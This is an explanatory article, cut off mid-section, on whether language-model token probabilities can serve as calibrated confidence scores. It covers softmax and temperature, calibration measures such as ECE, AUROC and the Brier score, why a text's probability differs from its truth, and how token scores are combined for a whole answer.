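# Token probabilities as a confidence score for language models, and what calibration requires

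## What token probabilities are and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the text so far. Software then picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Many programming interfaces for language models can return these token probabilities along with the answer, usually as natural logarithms, called logprobs. Since these probabilities are so easy to get, why shouldn't developers simply show them to users as a confidence score for how likely an answer is to be correct?

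Some companies that sell access to models have recommended something close to that. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a guide for developers using Google's Gemini models, calls logprobs "a direct measure of the model's confidence" and suggests accepting a classification only when its probability passes a threshold such as 90%. In Dong's example, a model labels a lukewarm sentence about a restaurant "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214, or a probability of about 0.98. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a guide the company has since archived, also proposes thresholds. In one of its examples, a model reads a short article on Ada Lovelace and outputs True or False for whether the article contains enough to answer a given question. For a question that the article only partly covers, the model output True with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI cautions that such a figure shows certainty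 in the classification, not whether the classification is correct.

We have to measure whether answers with a probability of 0.98 are right 98% of the time. To do so, we need a few definitions, and it helps to know first where the probability comes from.

### How a model arrives at a token probability

The network's raw output at each step is one real number per token, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_V$ of a vocabulary of $V$ tokens into probabilities:

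$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter. A token probability is a share of a fixed total, and it measures one continuation relative to the others in the vocabulary.

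For an answer of several tokens, the chain rule of probability multiplies the steps. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, then

$$P(y_1, \ldots, y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model might give "Charles" a probability of 0.90 and then, after "Charles", give "Darwin" 0.98. The two-token answer then has a probability of 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88. Equivalently, the logarithms of the token probabilities add up to the logarithm of the answer's probability. Each further token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no larger than 1, so long answers tend to have small probabilities whether or not they are right. Getting one usable score for an answer therefore requires choosing how to combine its token probabilities.

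Training determines these probabilities. The network predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that follows. If that probability is 0.44, the loss is 0.82, and if it is 0.08, the loss is 2.53. The procedure then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss.

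This loss favors predictions that match the actual frequencies. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with "blue" seven times in ten and with "grey" three times in ten. Predictions of 0.7 and 0.3 give an average loss of 0.61, while predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.76 and an even split gives 0.69. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) state in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, in expectation, the loss is lowest only when the predicted distribution equals the true conditional distribution. This is a good reason to take token probabilities seriously as probabilities of what text comes next.

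A model that has gone through only this stage is a base model, which continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. They train it further on instructions paired with good responses, and then use rewards, often derived from people's preferences between two responses, to make the preferred kind of response more probable. That last stage no longer trains the model to match the frequencies in any text.

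### Temperature

Between the logits and the chosen token, most systems apply one more setting. The temperature $T$ divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities do not change. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 doubles them, which is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The first option rises to 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84, and the second falls to about 0.16. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy vocabulary of four words, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1. At a temperature of 10 it falls to 0.27, and the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature does not change the network or the logits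 it produces.

So the probability with which a system samples a token can differ from the one the model computed, and a logprob may refer to either. According to its user guide, vLLM, open-source software for running language models, returns logprobs from the raw output by default, before temperature and other adjustments, and has a setting that switches to the adjusted values. In the case above, someone using the default would read 0.70 for an option that comes up 84% of the time. OpenAI seems to return raw values as well. In its recipe, a headline classifier runs at temperature 0, where the system always takes the top token, so the adjusted probability of that token would be 100%. But the label "Art" for a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut comes back with 97.23%.

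Anyone who reports a token probability as a confidence score should state the temperature used. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a study of predicting "likes" in Luxembourgish, reports a temperature of 1 and takes the probabilities of the tokens 0 and 1 from the full vocabulary. Some commercial models do not return token probabilities. According to an error message quoted by users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not support logprobs. Some OpenAI models did return them with reasoning switched off.

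### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if, among the answers with score $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct, and this holds for every value of $p$. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the score. Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, one expects 80 to be right. Accuracy is a different matter. On a standard set of images, Guo and colleagues compared an old five-layer network with a modern one of 110 layers. The modern network was more accurate, but its average confidence lay far above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy nearly agreed.

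Scores take too many values to check the equation at each one, so researchers usually sort the answers into bins by score, often ten of equal width, and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots that share on the vertical axis against the mean score on the horizontal axis. A calibrated score gives points on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. Some authors swap the axes, which puts overconfidence above the diagonal, as in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023).

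The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. Expected calibration error, or ECE, brings that in by weighting each bin's gap by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, acc the share correct and conf the mean score. Take 1,000 answers whose scores have only three values:

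| Score | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 420 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.055 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 195 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 0.55 | 200 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| All | 1,000 | 725 | 0.725 | | 0.085 |

The ECE is 0.085, so score and accuracy differ by 8.5 percentage points on average. The score matches accuracy exactly in the lowest group, but the mismatch is concentrated in the highest group, where a user has most reason to skip checking. A score of 0.95 implies 25 errors in that group's 500 answers, but there are 80.

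*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked three general-purpose models to judge whether a radiology report contained a mistake, and used the probability of the true-or-false token as the confidence score. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.085 for Qwen3-32B, 0.137 for Llama3.3-70B and 0.185 for Gemma3-27B. Small classifiers specialised for the task had a lower ECE, about 0.03, when they had at least six layers.

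If we replace the three scores with a score of 0.725 for all 1,000 answers, the answers fall into a single bin. Its mean score and accuracy are both 0.725, so the ECE is zero and the constant score is perfectly calibrated on these answers. But it doesn't help us decide which answers to double-check, because the 725 right answers and the 275 wrong ones have the same score. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses a constant score of 0.7 to make the point that calibration does not reveal which individual answers are right.

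The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) states the convention that a tie counts as one half. The example has 725 × 275 = 199,375 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher score in 99,450 of them, and 63,975 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.66. With the constant score, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A score that ranked every correct answer above every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1.

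AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Changing the scores 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 leaves it at 0.66 but makes the calibration much worse. A cruder check, which the Luxembourgish study also reports, compares the mean score of the correct answers with that of the wrong ones. In the example the means are 0.84 and 0.74, so a typical wrong answer still has a score that most people would find encouraging.

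In practice too, a score can be well calibrated but poor at separating correct answers from wrong ones, or the reverse. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) tests language models that interpret the internal activity of a language model, and one of its confidence scores uses log probabilities. With Gemma-2-9B, that score had a very low ECE of 0.037 and a weak AUROC of 0.666. With Gemma-3-27B, the ECE was four times as high, at 0.151, but the AUROC was 0.905. The Gemma-2 score is better for showing a percentage to a user, while the Gemma-3 score is far better for sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer, because that task depends on how the score ranks answers and hardly on its numerical values. *CALIBER* (2026) reports ECE, AUROC and a third measure, the Brier score, side by side for this reason.

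The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, where the outcome $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part (*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, 2026). The three-level score in the example has a Brier score of 0.194. The calibration part, which comes from the gaps between score and accuracy, is 0.009. The refinement part is 0.185, and it would remain even if each score equaled the true accuracy of its group, because the groups contain both right and wrong answers. The constant score has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of 0.199.

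The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the scores equal the true probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE is not proper, because predicting the overall accuracy every time pushes it towards zero. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies models that grade text, therefore prioritises the Brier score and log loss over ECE, so that an uninformative constant does not look strong. (Log loss is the cross-entropy from training, with right and wrong in place of tokens.) This protection is limited, and even a proper summary score is a poor substitute for looking at calibration and discrimination separately. On the 1,000 answers, the Brier score favours the three-level score (0.194 against 0.199), but log loss favours the constant (0.588 against 0.600) because it heavily penalises the 80 errors scored at 0.95.

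Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 100 answers have a score of 0.82 and 90 of them are right, while another 100 have a score of 0.88 and 80 are right. With ten bins, all 200 answers fall in the same bin, where the mean score and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups are separated and the ECE is 0.08. Small samples have the opposite effect and inflate ECE. In a bin of 20 answers with a true accuracy of 0.8, the observed accuracy will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average through chance alone, and ECE counts differences in either direction as positive gaps. The remedy is to recompute ECE with different bins. The radiology researchers tried 5 to 50 bins, and the ECE remained stable.

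### Which score, on which questions

All these measures use a score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer is correct, both from a particular set of questions. The constant score of 0.725 is calibrated only on a set where the model gets 72.5% of the questions right. On a harder set, where it gets 40% right, the same score overstates accuracy by 32.5 percentage points.

Even when scores vary from answer to answer, their calibration depends on the questions. The 500 answers at 0.95 in the example could consist of 300 about geography, of which 285 are right, and 200 about tax law, of which 135 are right. The accuracy would then be 0.95 for geography, which matches the score, but 0.675 for tax law. The publisher of a geography quiz could therefore honestly show "95%", but a tax adviser using the same model and the same way of computing the score could not.

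*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) found miscalibration on all three of its datasets, but the gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy differed considerably between them. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which studies African languages, uses each pair of a model and a language as its unit of analysis, with 287 such pairs in one comparison.

How the score is computed matters as much as which questions are used. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested 20 combinations of five open models and four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its correctness label fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which requested a best guess and a probability. The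 scores were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. The average ECE barely changed (0.309 and 0.308) because overconfidence had replaced underconfidence. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the prompt also changed how the answers ranked against each other. A statement such as "this model is well calibrated" omits both the prompt and the questions, and Kim and Kang's results suggest that changing the prompt alone can reverse it.

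Calibration applies to groups of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it makes little sense to call it calibrated. A score of 0.95 is accurate if 95% of the answers given that score, by the same method and on the same kind of question, are correct.

Developers of the large models have mostly not published calibration figures for any set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration. Anyone who wants the figure for a newer model will usually have to collect the model's answers to questions their own users ask, mark them right or wrong, and compute it.

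## Why the probability of a text is not the probability that it is true

In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that there is usually no reason to expect an assistant's token probabilities to match its accuracy. Marking the model's answers shows whether the two match, but not why they should. In Wagner and Abend's account, an output probability can estimate how often people write something, express the choice of a best answer, or estimate how often an event happens. A perfect model would give a different number in each case. The argument appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, *Express Your Doubts*, which recommends that models state probabilities as part of their answers.

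### Three ideal values for one coin

Wagner and Abend give the example of a model that has to continue the sentence "The coin landed on", where the coin lands heads 60% of the time.

A model that estimates how often people write something should give "heads" whatever share the word has in such texts. That share depends on the coin, but also on which tosses people bother to mention. Of 1,000 tosses, about 600 land heads and 400 land tails. If people write about every tails but only half of the heads, the texts contain 300 heads and 400 tails, so the ideal probability of "heads" is 300/700, or 0.43. More generally, if people report heads at a rate $r_H$ and tails at a rate $r_T$, then

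$$P(\text{text has "heads"}) = \frac{0.6\, r_H}{0.6\, r_H + 0.4\, r_T}$$

This can take any value from 0 to 1, and it equals 0.6 only when the two rates are the same. Real models seem to favour heads. Wagner and Abend cite experiments in which models did so even when the prompt described the coin as fair, because "heads" is the more common outcome in training text.

Now suppose the model has to predict a coin toss, and we judge it by how often it is right. If it always says "heads", it is right 60% of the time. If it says "heads" on a random 60% of tosses and "tails" on the rest, it is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The most accurate model therefore gives "heads" a probability of 1, even though the coin lands heads only 60% of the time.

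Someone who wants to know how the coin behaves needs the number 0.6. The direct way to get it is to ask the model for the probability, so that it writes "60%". Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction, because the answer is itself a distribution over outcomes.

Small changes in a prompt can switch a model from one of these tasks to another. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should match how often people continue that way. If the prompt quotes those words and asks which word is most likely to follow, the probability of "are" should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation. Wagner and Abend criticise Hu and Levy for expecting a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases. The difference between these tasks may also partly explain why Kim and Kang's token scores rose so sharply when they replaced the bare question with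 a prompt that asked for a best guess.

### When text and event do match

The probability of a text can equal the probability of the event it describes, but only under strict conditions. Wagner and Abend treat each text as written by someone with beliefs about the world and some way of turning them into words. If the writers have seen the outcome, they must have seen it correctly and must report it faithfully, whatever it is. Mistakes, lies and silence about the obvious all make the two probabilities differ.

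If the writers have not seen the outcome, their estimate of its probability has to be right, and they also have to choose their words at random in proportion to that estimate. Wagner and Abend write the text probability as a mixture over the ways $f$ in which writers turn their beliefs $b$ into words:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_f P(f \mid x)\, P(f(b) = y)$$

Suppose every writer knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time. If 70% of writers always name the likelier side and the other 30% name each side in proportion to its probability, the probability of "heads" in the text is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88. This is far from the true probability of 0.6, even though no writer has a false belief.

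Both cases assume that each outcome has only one wording. The philosophy paper *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) shows why that assumption is hard to drop, since probabilities attach to tokens while confidence attaches to propositions. A model can confirm that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone understates the model's confidence. We could divide the total probability of the affirmative tokens by the total for affirmative and negative tokens, but that ignores tokens like "probably" and "unsure", which also express a degree of confidence. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine a probability of 70% for "Yes" and 12% for "probably" into one number.

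### What people leave out and what they get wrong

People tend not to write down what everyone knows, and researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. The standard example comes from bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that "green banana" is 4.3 times as common as "yellow banana" in Google Books. If those were the only two options, a model that matched these frequencies exactly would give "yellow" a probability of 0.19.

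Paik and colleagues asked people how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of eleven colours. In Google Books, a colour word came before an object's name about 6% of the time if the object has one typical colour, and 20% of the time if it can have any colour, as a shirt can. The predictions of language models of the time, including GPT-2, matched the colours in text more closely than the colours people reported.

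Wagner and Abend use the banana example as evidence about language models in general, but larger models mostly name typical colours correctly. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave models five examples, then a prompt about the colour that most objects of a kind have. For objects with one typical colour, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters was right 82% of the time and PaLM with 540 billion 81%. Simple counts from Google Books were right 44% of the time, and the best of the older small models 43%.

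Even so, the large models may still be following text. Liu and colleagues point out that writers may rarely put an unusual colour next to a word like "most". A sentence about the colour of most bananas probably gives it as yellow, and a model that takes in the whole sentence can learn that.

Larger models and more data help less with information that people almost always leave out. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied models that learn from images and their captions. They estimate that only 0.1% of the billions of captions in LAION describe a visible spatial relation, such as one object being left of another. On tests of spatial relations, time, counting and negation, open models scored 54 points below people on average, and neither more data nor larger models closed the gap. Captions that annotators wrote under special instructions did help.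 The result is only suggestive for text-only models, but people leave information out of text too. For example, "people murder" is a more common phrase than "people breathe".

Complete and honest reports can mislead too, if the writers are wrong. Wagner and Abend use figures from a survey of American adults to imagine a model that answers "Earth is round" 80% of the time, "Earth is flat" 10% of the time and "Not sure" 10% of the time. That 10% is a fine estimate of how often people say the Earth is flat, but it is absurdly high as the probability that the Earth is flat. Each conversation would contain only one of the answers, so the user wouldn't learn that opinions differ, and in one conversation in ten the model would confidently say something false. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single answer that reports both the disagreement and the evidence.

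The share of people who say something can also underestimate the probability that it is true. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 60% of them will give the correct answer, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. To turn a share of opinions into a probability of truth, we need to know how people made their mistakes.

### Consistent errors and scattered ones

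There is a good argument that a text's probability is still related to its truth. People who are right about something tend to write the same thing, while mistaken answers can vary widely. A model that learns regularities might therefore give true statements more probability than their frequency alone would justify.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution $c$ with the probabilities of all the wrong solutions $w_1, \ldots, w_n$ that the error generator could have produced:

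$$S = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + P(w_1) + \cdots + P(w_n)}$$

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a share $S$ of 59.0%. Three smaller models showed no preference for it, although part of their shortfall came from probability they gave to solutions absent from the training text. When all the errors followed one false rule, the 86-million-parameter model's share was 48.8%, and it moved even closer to 50% after Krestnikov adjusted for solution length.

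The contrast held in models of up to 3 billion parameters, where the correct share was about 55–57% with random errors and 49–51% with the consistent rule. The share fell to 43–45% in another variant, in which the errors varied but a digit in the problem determined which one appeared.

So these models favoured solutions they could predict, and truth itself made little difference. Consistency isn't the whole explanation, since one false rule of a different design lost to the correct answer, which had a share of 55.6%. The models are also tiny by current standards, and a nine-point advantage is modest. Still, the result suggests that token probabilities should be most informative about truth on questions where mistakes are scattered. Krestnikov's models failed to filter out consistent errors, and a popular misconception or a worked-out false doctrine like the flat Earth has that same consistency.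 Frequency makes this worse, as the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs when the consistent false rule supplied 80% of the solutions.

### Prompts with known odds

For most questions nobody knows the correct probability, which makes it hard to check these ideas directly. Games of chance are an exception. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts such as "Flip a coin", told the models to respond only with the result, and recorded the token probabilities over five samples. They then repeated the experiment with wording that fixed the odds, such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". Every response was valid: no die landed on seven. But the probabilities were far from the odds, even with the explicit wording:

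| Prompt | True probability of each outcome | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fair six-sided die | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
| Random playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Random Shakespeare play | 0.026 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The coin always came up heads, and the die always landed on 4. Adding "fair" to the die prompt lowered GPT-4.1's probability slightly, from 0.96, but raised DeepSeek's from 0.3. When Toney-Wails and Wails discussed the scenarios with them in ordinary conversation, both models gave the correct odds.

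The figures are rough because there were only ten prompts with five samples each. The versions without explicit wording are also a weak test, because "Pick a Shakespeare play" has no correct probability and *Hamlet* is a good response. The coin and the die show more clearly that a model can put nearly all its probability on one outcome even when it has the information that this outcome is no likelier than the others. Wagner and Abend's accuracy argument allows this behaviour but doesn't predict it, because every guess about a fair coin is equally likely to be right.

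In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in which the prompt supplies the numbers. In one example, someone draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones. The probability of "red" should be just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

Lovering and colleagues hold that token probabilities ought to match such odds. Their best reason is that if a city has hundreds of equally good restaurants and a model recommends the same one to every user, the others lose out, even though each recommendation is fine on its own. Wagner and Abend would have the model state the odds and leave the random draw to something else.

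GPT-4o's answer is at least the best guess, since red is slightly more likely. Other models did worse. GPT-4o mini often chose whichever option came first in the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B often chose whichever came second, regardless of the number of marbles. The best guess depends on those numbers, so the difference between estimating and predicting does not justify these models' answers.

### Is overconfidence a category error?

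Wagner and Abend go further and say that much of the research on overconfident models makes a category error. If developers train a model to give its best answer, they should expect the probability it gives that answer to approach 1, whether or not the answer is likely to be right. For example, two models asked when Mark Bils was born might give the same date, with only one adding that it isn't sure. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date a high probability and express any doubt in their wording. On this view, high token probabilities combined with low accuracy don't indicate that anything has gone wrong.

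Income is a good test case because even a perfect predictor would often be unsure what someone earns from a few facts about them. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, gave language models ten facts about each of 160,000 people from US census data and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated the score from the probabilities of the answer tokens A and B, averaged over both orders of the options.

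Mean confidence was 0.07 below accuracy for the base version of Llama 3 70B and 0.22 above it for the post-trained version, but both versions had an AUROC of 0.86. Post-training had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1 without changing how well they ranked people, which is roughly what we would expect from Wagner and Abend's account.

The account fits the base models less well. Their scores clustered around 0.5, even for people whose income was fairly predictable. A tendency to favour the best answer can't produce underconfidence, so at least this part looks like an ordinary failure to estimate a probability.

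The word "category" is also misleading, because we can check the calibration of any number offered as a confidence score by comparing it with outcomes, whatever the model was trained to do. If an app shows "98%" beside answers that are right 80% of the time, the score is miscalibrated, even though the developer may also have made a category error. Adjustment can make token probabilities useful, which would be impossible if they really belonged to a different category from correctness. An AUROC of 0.86 indicates that they contain a lot of information about the outcome on the wrong scale, and we can correct the scale with labelled examples. Wagner and Abend explain well why we shouldn't assume that token probabilities are calibrated, but they don't give us a reason to stop measuring whether they are.

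### Asking for the probability

The case for stated probabilities is strongest when we look at what training rewards. Suppose a model states a probability $q$ that the biased coin lands heads, and we grade it with the Brier score. The expected score is

$$0.6\,(1-q)^2 + 0.4\,q^2$$

This is lowest, and so best, at $q = 0.6$, where it equals 0.24. Stating certainty in heads ($q = 1$) gives 0.40. Rewarding correct calls pushes the model's probability of saying "heads" to 1. If the reward instead depends on the accuracy of the stated probability, the model does best by stating 0.6.

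The correct odds that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek gave in conversation are weak evidence that models can state good probabilities in general. The odds of a coin or a die are textbook facts, but the chance that a model's date for Mark Bils's birth is right isn't written down anywhere. On the census task, asking for a number cut the ECE of GPT-4o mini from 0.24 to 0.05 and slightly lowered its AUROC, but the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3 70B hardly improved (0.27 to 0.25). Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. They regard this as a limit of the model's knowledge, which further training can improve, and suggest that a model could use its reasoning to build an explicit statistical model and take the probability from that.

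Keeling and Street raise a different difficulty. A model samples the tokens of its stated confidence, so it might write "75%" on one occasion and "90%" on the next. They conclude that no single statement can be treated as a direct reading of what the model believes. This matters less to someone who only wants a usable score, because they can average several statements and check whether answers marked 75% are right 75% of the time, without settling whether the model has beliefs.

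*Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". That seems too strong, because under Wagner and Abend's own conditions, token probabilities would equal event probabilities if the model had learned from complete and faithful reports. Cruz and colleagues tested something close to this, a logistic regression fitted to 1.5 million census records with known incomes. It computes a probability from a few inputs without stating it in words, and its ECE was 0.03. It had learned from recorded outcomes in the population they tested it on. A language model's token probabilities could in principle become calibrated in the same way if it were trained on answers to its users' questions, marked right or wrong.

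## How the probabilities of tokens become a score for an answer

To score a whole answer, developers have to choose which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities, and different choices can give the same answer very different scores.

### Multiplying and averaging

The most direct score is the product of the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$ of the answer's $T$ tokens. By the chain rule, this is the probability that the model writes exactly this answer when sampling at a temperature of 1. The score takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities while it writes. However, the product tends to be lower for longer answers. Five tokens at 0.9 give a product of 0.59, and twenty tokens at 0.9 give 0.12. An app that accepts answers above 0.5 would keep the short answer and reject the long one, although every token in both had the same probability.

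The usual remedy is the geometric mean:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

With the geometric mean, the five-token and twenty-token answers both score 0.9. The geometric mean is the inverse of perplexity, a common measure of how badly a model predicts a text. It also adds almost no computation, but it is no longer the probability of any event, so there is even less reason to expect it to match the rate of correct answers.

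Averaging can also hide a low probability on the one token that matters. Suppose a model writes a twenty-token sentence about Darwin in which the year has a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nineteen tokens has 0.99. If the year is wrong, the sentence is wrong, however predictable the other words were. The product of the probabilities is 0.25, but the geometric mean is 0.93, and the arithmetic mean is even less sensitive to the year, at 0.96.

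### Which tokens to count

On a multiple-choice question, the whole decision sits in one token, the letter of the chosen option. The score is then simply the probability of that letter, or its share among the $K$ options:

$$s_{\text{letter}} = \frac{P(\text{chosen letter} \mid x)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\text{letter}_k \mid x)}$$

The largest test of this score in medicine used older models. In 2024, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam (*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, 2025). They asked each model to give a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100 in a fixed sentence. They compared the stated confidence with the probability of the letter, which they did not divide by the total probability of all the options.

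The letter's probability ranked answers better than stated confidence did in all nine models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.70 for GPT-3.5 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence. The models nearly always stated a confidence above 80, whether or not they were right.

The score ranked answers well but was not suitable for display. The threshold that best separated GPT-4's correct answers from its wrong ones rounds to 100%. Above it, 94% of the answers were right, compared with only 57% below it. An answer with a score of 99% therefore fell in the less accurate group, but a doctor who saw "99%" on a screen would probably have assumed the answer was reliable.

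Bentegeac and colleagues also tried perplexity over the model's full reply, which ranked answers worse than a score from the answer letter alone in every model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 with the full reply and 0.84 with the letter alone. This is probably because the rest of the reply consisted of prescribed wording and the confidence figure, which add noise to the score.

When a model works through a problem before answering, averaging token probabilities over the whole response can give a better calibrated score than averaging over the answer alone. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested five open models on about 2,000 mathematical word problems from three datasets. They computed arithmetic and geometric means over the final number alone and over the whole response. The arithmetic mean over the whole response had a lower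 ECE than either mean over the final number in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on the dataset GSM8K, its ECE was 0.053, against 0.166 for the arithmetic mean over the final number.

When a model works through a math problem before answering, the probability of the final number is a poor guide to whether the answer is right, because that number mostly repeats the result of the working. If the working contains a mistake, the wrong number it leads to is still a likely continuation. Llama got 82% of the problems right on GSM8K but only 35% on the harder GSMHard. If overconfidence accounts for all of the calibration error, its answer tokens had a mean score of about 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.97 on GSMHard.

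However, the score for the whole response didn't follow the difficulty of the problems much better. By the same reasoning, its mean on GSMHard was about 0.81, and on GSM8K it must have been between 0.77 and 0.88. So part of the good result on GSM8K is a coincidence, because the average token in a worked solution has a probability of roughly 0.8 and the model solves roughly 80% of those problems. On GSMHard, the Brier score of the whole-response score was 0.42, while a constant score of 0.35 would have given 0.23.

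The token probabilities in the worked steps still help indicate whether an answer is correct. Ma and colleagues plotted the average token probability over the course of Llama's responses. The averages for correct and incorrect responses were similar at first, since many responses open with the same phrases, and then diverged. The geometric mean also had a lower ECE than the arithmetic mean for all five models on GSMHard, perhaps because an occasional improbable step lowers it more.

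The medical results use AUROC and the mathematical results use ECE, but both suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a score should include the tokens in which the model reaches its answer. This is one token for a multiple-choice letter without reasoning and can be hundreds for a worked solution.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

P(True), a method from a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, turns any answer into a one-token question. After the model has answered, a new prompt shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score is

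$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

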